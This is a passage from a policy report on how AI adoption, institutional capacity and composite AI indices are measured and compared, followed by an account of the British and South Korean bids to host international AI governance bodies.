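Actual American figures show the same effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses Census data and reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census result with a survey of individuals and a survey of executives.

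| Unit | Period | US rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Employees of those firms, in the same survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Employees of firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Weighting accounts for the difference between the first two rows, because both come from the same answers. It cannot fully account for the 78% figure, which is also weighted by employment but comes from different respondents. Allen thinks executives may know more about their firms' AI use than the people who fill in the Census form, but may also feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency.

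### Usage data from AI companies and payment firms

Some AI companies publish country reports based on data from their own products. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI, and Anthropic compares countries by how much they use its Claude models relative to their population. These reports can appear quickly and do not depend on anyone's memory. But they measure use by people, including students and hobbyists, so they cannot show what share of firms use AI.

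Each supplier can also observe only its own services directly. If a Korean shipyard runs an open-weight model on its own servers, that use would not count in Anthropic's figures. A country whose companies prefer local or Chinese products would also appear to lag. A supplier's report is therefore better evidence of where that supplier is popular than of which country's companies use AI most.

Payment records come closer to measuring business use. Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, checks which firms pay for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put the share at 46.6% in January 2026 and called the old Census question confusing. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's data, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September.

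Ramp's criticism of the old Census question was reasonable, but its figure is still higher than the Census rate, which was about 24% in September with the new question. Ramp's figure should be too low, because payment records leave out free tools. The more likely explanation for the gap is that firms in the payment data are more inclined to use AI than the average American business, though the Census question may still miss some users.

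Online surveys can have the same bias. The OECD surveyed small and medium-sized firms through online platforms and found that 61% used AI, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report*. Official statistics put the figure at 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The OECD's respondents were more digitally advanced than most, and the report acknowledged that they did not fully represent small and medium-sized firms.

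### Seoul's first place in the AI Cities Index

In October 2026 Seoul's city government announced that the city had ranked third overall in the new AI Cities Index and first in one of its three categories. The index, by the British newspaper The Observer, ranked 57 cities in 36 countries using 50 indicators. *Seoul claims top spot in global AI adoption* (Jhoo, 2026) calls the category "implementation", while *Seoul ranks third globally in AI cities index, tops AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) calls it "adoption and use". Both headlines refer to it as "AI adoption".

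The category measures how well prepared a city is to deploy AI in business, government, education and communities, based on its institutions, infrastructure and skills. Some of the 50 indicators may reflect actual use, but a city could score highly even if most of its firms had yet to start using AI. Seoul's score therefore does not show that its companies use AI more than companies anywhere else.

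The examples that accompanied the ranking are mostly public services and support schemes. Jhoo describes a municipal committee that oversees 61 AI projects, including autonomous night buses, flood forecasts for 15 major roads and welfare calls to isolated residents. Seoul also helps small companies get computing power and technical advice. These examples are good evidence of an active city government, which is a form of institutional capacity, but they do not show what share of firms use AI.

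The ranking also covers a city, whereas the South Korean government is bidding as a country and Incheon wants the campus of the Global AI Hub. When Mayor Oh Se-hoon announced the result, he linked it to business growth and residents' quality of life, not to hosting an international organisation. A national bid that cites the ranking would be using one city's preparedness to support a claim about the whole country's use of AI.

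### Is adoption a qualification for hosting?

Nothing in the records of the Green Climate Fund, the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat or the European weather centre suggests that the choice of host depended on how widely local firms used a technology. Even the Fund's long list of criteria did not include the number of companies in the country that used clean energy. The UN's conditions for the co-chairs of its AI Dialogue do not mention AI use either. These cases are few and most have nothing to do with AI, so adoption might still help a future bidder. For now, it is only a claim that bidders make, and its value depends on the arguments for it.

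One argument is that a country whose firms use AI widely will learn early where it works and where it fails. That knowledge would be useful to a body that writes standards, but a high adoption rate can include a lot of shallow use. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

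In a survey of small and mid-sized EU companies, 42% said they used AI or related systems to manage staff, but most of those companies described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

The European questionnaire also covers whether firms that process personal data with AI check the results for bias by sex, age, ethnic origin and other characteristics. This question is more relevant than the one behind the headline rate. If many firms in a country ran these checks, a standards body could use their experience, but only if they shared it.

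Adoption is also valuable because an international body could use local hospitals, factories or transport systems as test sites. This could matter for the Global AI Hub, where UN agencies are supposed to work on applying AI. Seoul's buses and flood forecasts are promising examples, because visiting specialists could examine how they perform in daily use. A survey of firms would miss them, though, because they are city services. A bidder would do better to offer access to particular sites, with an agreement on data and safety, than to quote a national adoption rate.

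Results from a rich city may also be of limited use elsewhere. Many UN agencies do much of their work in poorer countries, where a flood-forecasting system may have to run with fewer sensors and unreliable electricity. A test site in a country with low adoption could be more informative for those agencies, while the UN's scientific panel doesn't need test sites.

Bidders can also argue that high adoption gives a body more companies to work with, but the number of such companies depends on the size of the economy as well as the adoption rate. A country with 100,000 firms and 20% adoption has 20,000 firms using AI, twice as many as a country with 20,000 firms and 50% adoption. Most bodies would need only a few dozen partners, and large companies in most advanced economies already use AI. In Finland, 83% of firms with at least 100 employees do. For a body that tests or regulates frontier models,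 the most important partners are frontier developers, which middle powers lack.

A stronger argument is that adoption gives a country a stake in the rules, though this supports membership more than hosting. If a country's banks and manufacturers depend on AI, badly designed rules will cost them money, so their government has a reason to take part and to keep paying its share. But those companies may also want cheap access to AI and few obligations, and the government may press their case. That would make it harder to follow Jenks's advice to protect the body from its host's influence.

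Countries that use little AI have a stake too. Some want affordable access, and others want protection from systems that foreign companies and governments deploy.

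## How institutional capacity is measured, and how rankings combine the measures

A country whose firms use AI widely may still have few officials who can test a model or organise an international secretariat. Such institutional capacity is harder to count than chips or firms. Some analysts look at separate evidence, such as the tests an institute has run or the powers a regulator holds, while others rank countries with a composite index. A rank is easy to quote in a bid, but small changes in method can change it a lot.

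### What outsiders can observe

Institutional capacity has at least five observable parts: the technical staff and budget of a country's AI institute, the institute's access to unreleased models, the state's legal powers over developers, its diplomatic staff, and its experience running international secretariats.

Staff and budgets are hard to compare across AI institutes because the institutes are different kinds of organisation. The American institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and Singapore's grew out of a university research centre. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and also enforces the AI Act. A headcount would give a lawyer in Brussels the same weight as an engineer in London who tries to break a model's safeguards.

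Large budgets may also pay for things other than institutional capacity. India has nearly $1.3 billion for AI infrastructure over five years, as The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* reports, and plans a national AI Governance Group with support from technical experts. The $1.3 billion does not measure how many people in government can test a model, though a minister could cite it as proof of public commitment to AI.

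An institute's past work is a better guide to its capacity. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For one test, AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. It gave three recent American models an average of ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It has also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

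In December 2026 the institute reported tests of two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network. It ran both with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do with a closed model, so the tests required OpenAI's cooperation. They also required staff who could build and harden a network and understand what the models did inside it, but they did not require a British developer of frontier models.

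Other British officials learn about foreign models by using them. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how a joint centre of the science department and the National Cyber Security Centre is exploring the use of frontier models to defend government systems.

Past tests do not guarantee future access, as Anthropic showed in September when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

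### Legal powers and diplomatic experience

Laws are easier to count than skills, but a count can mislead because it doesn't show what the laws require. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Japan and South Korea have passed national AI laws. Yet neither country requires developers to evaluate their models, a requirement that Schwab and colleagues found only in the EU.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, provides for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would test AI systems. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) describes the bill as the first federal blueprint for independent evaluation, and adds that the White House is discussing how to review frontier models before release.

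Singapore relies more on cooperation with companies. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* summarises a talk in which the minister Josephine Teo described a trial with Google to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Teo also called for technical standards and independent third-party verification.

The table below shows this evidence for seven jurisdictions. The last two columns give scores out of 100 from the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled for the British consultancy Oxford Insights.

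| Jurisdiction | Technical work | Legal powers over developers | Policy capacity | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 30 frontier systems studied | No duty to evaluate models | 100 | 92.3 |
| EU | AI Office oversees general-purpose models | Binding duty to evaluate models | | |
| United States | Testers received Mythos 5.1 before release | Federal bill on outside evaluation | 92.5 | 82.5 |
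| Japan | Belongs to the network of institutes | National AI law, no duty to evaluate | 70.0 | 80.5 |
| South Korea | Belongs to the network of institutes | National AI law, no duty to evaluate | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| Singapore | Belongs to the network; trial with Google | No duty to evaluate models | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| India | Not in the network; expert group planned | No duty to evaluate models | 96.0 | 64.0 |

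The index rates only countries, so the EU has no score, even though its AI Office has the strongest legal mandate in the table. On policy capacity, India scores the same as South Korea, and Serbia and Egypt get full marks, as the UK does. That pillar measures whether a government has a clear AI policy, commits resources to it and cooperates internationally, but not whether its officials can test a frontier model. Iida and colleagues observe that many governments still lack dedicated funding for AI.

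Diplomatic capacity has no standard measure. Johnson's count of headquarters gives a rough idea of experience, but international staff run those organisations, so a host may learn little about running them beyond handling visas, buildings and security. Coordinating a body is closer to running one than hosting is, and the UK has coordinated the network of AI institutes and the international report on AI safety.

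### Asking officials and experts

Interviews can capture what laws and budgets leave out, such as whether regulators trust outside testers. In early 2026 Fathom, an American nonprofit, commissioned more than 50 interviews to find out what makes a country ready for independent verification, in which an organisation other than the developer or the state checks an AI system. The interviews covered policy leaders, regulators, civil society and industry figures across Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the UK.

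Fathom concluded that readiness for third-party evaluation follows a pattern consistent enough to assess from one jurisdiction to another, and identified five factors that affect where such evaluation can become established. This is relevant to an international testing body, which would want independent testers as partners in many countries. But a country could support those testers well without being a good place for a secretariat.

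The study drew on fifty interviews across six places, or about eight per place. All six are wealthy, and two overlap because France belongs to the EU. No interviews took place in China or in any poorer country, so the pattern may not hold for much of the UN's membership. Readiness is also partly a matter of opinion in this study. A stronger test would apply the five factors to other countries now and check a few years later where independent testing has developed.

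Fathom also has a reason to find that countries are ready for its model of independent verification, or could be, because it wants them to adopt it. Fathom says legislators in California, Ohio and Virginia have introduced bills based on the model, and it is working with partners in the UK and the EU to spread it abroad. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it refuses corporate donations, including from frontier AI developers.

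Surveys reach more people. Public First's *Methodology* describes an online survey of 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries, about 300 in each. The resulting index rates the environment for AI adoption in the public sector. Only 36% of respondents worked in national government, roughly 110 per country if the proportion was similar everywhere. Most of the others worked for local or regional bodies. Their answers may show whether civil servants are getting used to AI, but few respondents would ever be involved in hosting an international body, for example by negotiating its headquarters agreement.

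### How compilers build a composite index

The first step in building an index is choosing indicators. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* has 29, in four groups: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Most are only indirectly linked to AI, such as fixed telephone lines, the mean tariff rate and the reliability of the post, which the IMF uses as a sign of good logistics and digital technology. These choices are defensible for measuring how well prepared an economy is to adopt AI, which is the index's purpose. None of the indicators covers AI institutes, model testing, diplomats or experience with international organisations.

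The compilers then put the indicators on a common scale, because they cannot add telephone lines to tariffs. The IMF uses the formula

(x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

where x is the country's own figure. The country with the lowest value gets 0 and the country with the highest gets 1.

A country's score can therefore fall because another country's capacity grows. Suppose an index counted technical staff at AI institutes, and the figures ranged from 0 to 200. A country with 50 staff would score 50 / 200 = 0.25. If the largest institute grew to 500, that country's score would fall to 0.10, even though it still had 50 staff.

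Scaling also involves a choice between totals and rates. Total investment favours large countries, while investment per person favours small rich ones. The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media created and The Observer now publishes, uses both, according to SecurityInformed.

The IMF gives its four groups of indicators equal weight and averages the indicators within each group, so an indicator counts for more if its group is small. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, so each determines 1/4 × 1/10 = 2.5% of the total. Regulation and ethics has only two, so each determines 12.5%. One of these two is a survey of how well people think the law adapts to digital business, and it counts five times as much as the number of internet users.

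Finally, the compilers combine the weighted scores, usually by adding them up, so a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, low scores pull the total down more, and a zero in any area makes the total zero.

Careful compilers check how much these choices matter. The IMF recalculated its index using principal component analysis, which derives weights from how the indicators vary together, and reports equivalent results. This reduces concern about the weights, but it doesn't test whether the IMF chose the right indicators, since both versions used the same ones.

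### Two countries, two winners

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose country A is strong in frontier models, and country B has wider corporate AI adoption and better institutions. Each has three scores out of 100, one for each of these measures.

| | Models | Adoption | Institutions | Equal weights | Weights of 60/20/20 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 30 | 50 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
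| Country B | 20 | 70 | 85 | 58.3 | 43.0 | 49.2 |

With equal weights, country A's total is (80 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 53.3, and country B wins with 58.3. If models count for 60% and the other two scores for 20% each, A's total is

0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 64,

and B's is 43. The geometric mean for A is the cube root of 80 × 30 × 50, or 49.3. B gets 49.2, because its low score for models pulls it down.

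A weight well below 60% would also change the winner. If adoption and institutions share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once models count for more than about 38%. Equal weighting gives models 33%, so raising their weight by just over five percentage points puts A ahead, and two reasonable compilers could easily differ by that much.

Adding the scores may be the wrong way to select a host, because strong AI models do not make up for being unable to grant an organisation legal immunity. The Green Climate Fund's entry conditions for its regional offices avoided this problem. A similar rule could require a score of at least 60 for institutions, which would exclude country A regardless of the weights. A body that needed frontier models in its host country might instead require at least 30 for models, which would exclude country B.

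### Four rankings compared

Four widely used indices differ at almost every step. The Stanford index in the table is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, described in a paper of the same name by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024).

| Index | What it measures | Countries | Indicators | Weights and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | Whether a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 195 | 69 | Total is not a simple average of its six pillars |
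| IMF | Preparedness to adopt AI, as of 2023 | 174 | 29 | Four groups count equally |
| Stanford | Level of AI activity, development and impact | 36 | 42 | Experts set the weights, and users can change them |
| The Observer | Implementation, innovation and investment | 93 | 108 | Mixes totals with figures relative to population and economy |

The figures for The Observer come from Taiwan News, which reported on its latest edition. Stanford's indicator count is from 2024.

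The four indices agree that the United States is at or near the top, but they disagree sharply about some other countries.

| Country | Oxford Insights | IMF | Stanford | The Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | Near the top | 1 | 1 |
| China | 8 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| UK | 3 | | 5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 5 | | 4 | 5 |
| India | 27 | 72 | 3 | Below 16 |

India ranks 72nd in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index (INDIAai, *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*) and 3rd in a Stanford release that used data for 2024 (Republic World, 2025). Much of the difference is probably due to India's size. Stanford counts totals, such as publications and private investment, which can be large in a country of more than a billion people. The IMF mostly uses rates, such as internet users per 100 inhabitants. Both ranks can be right, because Stanford's reflects how much AI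 activity India has and the IMF's reflects how well equipped its average inhabitant or firm is to use AI.

The weights also affect countries' ranks in practice. India's six pillar scores from Oxford Insights average 69.5, but its published total is 66.6, so the pillars cannot all count equally. The previous edition had three pillars, which did count equally, according to *Data Critique*, a page from a UCLA web project. A simple average of the six new pillars would move Denmark from 11th place to 5th and China from 8th to 12th.

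Changes in method also make it hard to compare years. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford index between 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 edition, the compilers replaced their question about readiness to use AI in public services with the broader one in the table. China may well have improved, but part of the 15-place rise could come from the new question.

Stanford's rankings for past years have also changed. Its 2024 release ranked the UK third and India fourth for 2023, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The next release ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to India Weekly. The UK ranked fifth for 2024, two places below its original 2023 rank but one above its revised rank. India rose four places from its revised 2023 rank, but only one from its original rank. Stanford plans another update by the end of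 2026.

Compilers also make ordinary mistakes. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores and ranks in December 2025 and replaced them in January. By then, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported the Philippines in 49th place. The corrected rank is 43rd, a change of six places, which is nearly as large as the seven-place gain reported for the whole year. The correction also moved South Korea from 8th to 5th and China from 6th to 8th. A bidder that quotes the December edition may be using a withdrawn rank.

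### Who compiles the index

The compiler's purpose can affect a ranking before any calculation starts. In July 2026, a Chinese state research institute published an index of 46 countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after the WAICO signing. One of the index's five categories is international cooperation. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the index gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, and showed the gap narrowing from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025.

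Stanford's latest release also gives the United States about 78 points, but it gives China only 36.95. The two indexes use different scales, so their scores do not contradict each other, and the Chinese index still places the United States clearly first. But speakers can quote whichever index makes China's gap with the United States look smaller or larger, depending on their argument. Iida and colleagues rank China 8th but think its true position is higher, because foreigners have trouble observing what its government does with AI.

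The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, rates 90 countries on how well their AI governance fits democratic values, and its order differs from those above. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, presented 2026 results that put Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the UK in the top tier. The United States, which is first in three of the four rankings above, is in the third tier. This index comes closer to measuring how much other governments might trust a host, though many UN members would dispute its standards.

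*The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (Portulans Institute, 2025) sorts AI indexes into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governance, ethics and democratic values, with a few covering both. A newer composite index, published in February (OECD, 2026), helps governments track how far they have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI. None of these indexes is meant for choosing which country should host an international AI governance body.

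### What a rank says about a host

A rank can show how far a bidder is from its own goals. South Korea aims to be among the top three AI powers. It ranks fifth in the Oxford index, fourth in Stanford's and fifth in the Observer's. These indices use very different methods, so their agreement is better evidence than any single rank. South Korea appears close to its goal but still short of it.

Ranks are much weaker evidence of fitness to host. Switzerland, an experienced host, ranks only 26th in the Oxford index, and its policy capacity score of 39 is below Cuba's 46.5. The score may be a fair measure of Swiss AI policy, but the index was not designed to measure what an international organisation needs from its host.

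A country with a low rank can still lead a body. Saint Kitts and Nevis ranks 170th in the Oxford index, yet one of its diplomats is co-chairing the UN's AI Dialogue.

High ranks partly reflect wealth. The World Bank finds that high-income countries dominate the top of the IMF index, although some poorer countries do better than their economies would suggest. Relying on such ranks to select a country would therefore favour rich countries, even if nobody had openly decided to favour them, and would conflict with the regional balance that many governments want. Voters who had backed Namibia or Port of Spain would have good reason to object.

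The IMF warns that its index includes subjective assessments and advises using it to find areas for improvement rather than to rank countries. WITSA, an alliance of technology industry associations, scores 105 economies in *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026) but deliberately publishes no overall ranking. Readers can still sort the economies by total score, but the seven pillar scores are more informative.

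Separate scores would also help a government choosing a host. If the new body will test models, the government can ask what each candidate's evaluators have tested, who gave them access and whether that access is likely to continue. If it will mainly hold meetings and write reports, the draft headquarters agreement and the number of diplomatic missions in the city matter more. A candidate could be well suited to either role whether it ranks 3rd or 30th in the world.

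## The British and South Korean bids

The UK and South Korea, two AI middle powers that rank high in several of these indices, have tried to become centres of international AI governance. In 2023 the British government wanted a future global regulator to be based in London, and since 2025 South Korea has been trying to host the AI work of UN agencies.

### Sunak's case for London

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak began the British campaign on a visit to Washington in June 2023. Unnamed sources told The Japan Times that he wanted any global AI regulator to be based in London, because Britain had the necessary expertise and technology companies. A few days later, in remarks prepared for London Tech Week, he said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home'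 of AI regulation* (2023).

No such regulator existed, and governments had not agreed to create one. Sunak therefore faced no written criteria or rival bids, and he chose the evidence himself. According to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023), he told the BBC that no democratic country except the United States could match Britain's investment, research quality and number of AI companies. His office said Britain also had world-leading universities, a digitally literate population and more "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over $1 billion) than France and Germany combined.

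Most of these claims concerned the strength of British industry and universities, which would help a regulator mainly by supplying staff. Two others were more relevant to governing AI. The government had given £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce to work on AI safety, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the month before. A testing body would need such contacts to get access to models.

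Britain might also have seemed a less threatening host than the United States or China because it is a mid-sized country. But it is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and a close American ally, so governments that distrusted the United States had little reason to see Britain as neutral.

### Doubts about the British bid

Critics said that Britain had lost influence by leaving the European Union. When American and EU officials met in Sweden in May 2023 to discuss rules for AI, Britain was absent. This was a serious weakness, since a global regulator would have needed both the United States, which had jurisdiction over most frontier developers, and the EU, which was drafting the most detailed AI law.

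Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate", and his AI minister ruled out AI legislation in the next session of Parliament. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, then nearing completion, and President Joe Biden's newly signed executive order. Sunak argued that governments had to be able to test models and understand what they could do before regulating them. That was a good argument for a public testing institute, but a weaker one for basing a global regulator in Britain, which had chosen not to regulate AI yet.

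The United States was friendly to the British bid but pursued its own plans. Biden had said in June that he looked to Sunak to "lead the effort" on international action. In late October Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute, and a week later the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American one at his Bletchley Park summit. She said that countries had to cooperate but that "we will compete as nations". Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about American policy at a separate event to get more press attention.

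Anand Menon, who directed the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg the timing was "insensitive". British and American officials denied any tension, and a British official said the US had given notice of its institute months earlier. Either way, the US government intended to build its own capacity to test American models, which left less for a body in London to do.

Britain also trailed the United States in investment. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion in 2022, less than a third of the Chinese total and less than a tenth of the American one. Even if Sunak was right that Britain led the other democracies, he could still have far less leverage over developers than the US government had.

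### What Britain obtained

At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a joint statement on AI. President Biden did not attend, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only leader from the G7 group of large rich democracies to come besides the British prime minister. But senior people from the AI companies came, and Chinese and American representatives stood on the same stage.

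Sunak had asked Biden to support the summit before announcing it. His support probably helped with attendance, though the guest list alone does not show how much it mattered compared with British diplomacy and public alarm about AI. Britain's advantage was also temporary, because South Korea and France had already agreed to hold the next two summits and Britain has no permanent role in the series.

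The International AI Safety Report has lasted longer. At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the research on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Britain provided the secretariat through its new institute. The secretariat organises the writing and review, while Bengio and the other experts decide what the report says. They published an interim version before the Seoul summit in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

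The secretariat is part of a British public institute, so Britain did not need a headquarters agreement, and the staff work under British law and on a British budget. This made the secretariat quick to set up, but a future British government could cut its funding or change its staff's priorities without asking the other countries. The UN's scientific panel now publishes its own assessment, and governments may eventually ask why they need both reports, although the British-backed one concentrates on the most capable models and the UN panel's remit is wider.

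Britain's most substantial gain is its national institute. The government created it alone, and its tests of frontier models have given Britain expertise that other governments want. Britain also coordinates the network of such institutes that, according to UKTIN, ten countries and the EU agreed to build at the Seoul summit. But the institute still relies on voluntary access to foreign models, as Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 showed.

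By December 2026 no city, including London, had the global regulator Sunak described. Britain had instead gained a role in preparing scientific assessments and developing tests. It could start this work with its own money and the consent of a few partners, while a regulator would have required many governments to accept its authority.

### South Korea's steps from APEC to Geneva

South Korean politicians also began by citing industrial strength. In September 2025 the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, argued that South Korea could attract a "UN AI headquarters" because it was strong in physical AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. The UN had no such headquarters to award. Koo proposed combining American software with Korean manufacturing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025). He also wanted a registration system for robots and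 self-driving vehicles, and said South Korea could play a central part in UN discussions about one.

The first international step came at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, which ended on 1 November 2025. APEC is a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Officials later told The Asia Business Daily that the leaders had agreed to locate an Asia-Pacific AI centre in South Korea, after some countries objected and a Korean negotiator worked through the night (*Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids*, 2026). The officials described the centre as the country's first international AI body.

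The leaders adopted a weaker text, in which they "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy" to establish the centre, which will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea" (APEC, 2025). In the same sentence they acknowledge similar efforts by other economies. The centre is meant to provide training, encourage innovation and help countries in the region share information. The leaders did not promise money or staff, or give the centre authority over AI in the region. The centre is therefore closer to a national institute with an international purpose than to an international organisation hosted by South Korea.

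The location of the APEC centre is a separate question from that of the Global AI Hub. The industrial city of Pohang campaigned for the centre in December 2025, citing its universities, its energy supply and an existing Asia-Pacific physics centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Korea's Leading Industrial City to the Hub of Asia-Pacific AI Cooperation*. *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다* (박, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the government was also preparing a special AI district as part of an "Asia-Pacific AI hub", another idea from the summit.

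After the summit, Kim Woo-chang, the president's secretary for AI policy, proposed bringing the AI work of other international organisations to South Korea. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok took charge of a cross-government task force. It first met on 10 March 2026 to prepare for hosting the headquarters of a platform that would coordinate AI work across UN agencies, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026).

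A week later, in Geneva, South Korea signed a letter of intent with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Organization for Migration, the ITU, the World Health Organization, the World Food Programme and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The prime minister had met the heads of the labour, migration and health agencies beforehand, and they expressed support, according to his office. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) explains that the letter records a willingness to cooperate but is not binding, and that the parties still had to negotiate the hub's governance, structure and funding.

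The number of partners grew on 21 May, when South Korea issued a joint statement in Seoul with nine international organisations. The new partners were the UN's environment, refugee and children's agencies. Five development banks also took part: the World Bank, the Asian and Inter-American development banks, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration.

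Digital Today lists three tasks for the hub: helping developing countries adopt AI, including through policies and technical standards; helping organisations share data and models; and developing tools and trying them in practice. The banks could then fund wider use of the successful tools. Koo suggested linking the hub to a separate AI centre for the development banks. The World Bank has had an AI and digital knowledge centre in Songdo, a district of Incheon, since December 2025. Working groups are to settle the details and draw up a plan in phases.

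### Did seven countries compete for the hub?

A few days after the May ceremony, officials told The Asia Business Daily that seven countries had competed to host the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. A senior official said the others had offered "enormous contributions", far larger than South Korea's, but the officials did not give the amounts. They also said that American and European employees of the organisations would have preferred a Western location.

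The officials gave several reasons why South Korea won, the most detailed being that it had a plan ready when the UN did not. They said UN agencies were competing with one another, had lost American funding and lacked AI specialists. South Korea proposed that the agencies first build a shared AI platform with a common pool of experts, and then each apply AI to its own projects. The plan went back to November 2024, when Lee Jae-myung, now president, was leading the opposition. His Democratic Party created a committee on future governance, and two of its members, Kim Woo-chang and the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho, drafted a proposal for an alliance of UN agencies.

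Cha also lobbied senior UN officials in person, whom he had met while teaching at the University of Manchester and working for Doctors Without Borders. The officials also credited South Korea's technology and finances, and its view of AI as a basic social good. They said the agencies regarded South Korea as a place to share data safely without depending on the United States or China.

This is the winner's account, and everyone quoted in it had a reason to make the victory look difficult. It gives much of the credit to the president and his party. No UN agency or rival government appears to have publicly confirmed that seven countries competed. The ITU's note on the May event calls such initiatives "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere" but does not mention other candidates. The head of the ILO expressed appreciation for South Korea's proposal, according to The Asia Business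 Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026). Both statements confirm that the agencies welcomed the project, but not that they had turned down larger offers.

Switzerland's behaviour is also hard to interpret. The day after the signing in Geneva, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, requested a phone call with Kim Min-seok. Kim explained the hub and asked Switzerland to take an interest, and Parmelin said he wanted to keep discussing it. Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub* presents Switzerland as a country whose support South Korea wanted. Parmelin could have been trying to restore good relations after Switzerland lost a bid, or he could have been asking about a project Switzerland had never bid for.

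The officials say the idea of gathering the agencies' AI work in one country came from the presidential office in Seoul after the APEC summit, so it is also unclear how six other governments could have bid for the same hub by the following March. Those governments may have offered to host individual agencies' AI offices, and the officials may have counted those offers as rival bids. The American offer especially needs explaining, because the officials say the United States had suspended funding to the UN.

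The agencies also do not have to choose a single partner. UNDP leads an AI hub in Rome with Italy's industry ministry. The hub opened in 2025, has the G7's endorsement and works with African partners, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026). Officials from a South Korean province have visited it to learn how it works with companies. UNDP's signature in Geneva is good evidence that it wants to work with South Korea, but it does not show that South Korea beat other bidders.

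### Independence from the United States and China

South Korea has its own AI developers, makes memory chips that the whole industry needs, and is an American treaty ally. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026) argues that the country therefore cannot present itself as neutral in the way Switzerland does, and would do better to promise that no single power will control the hub.

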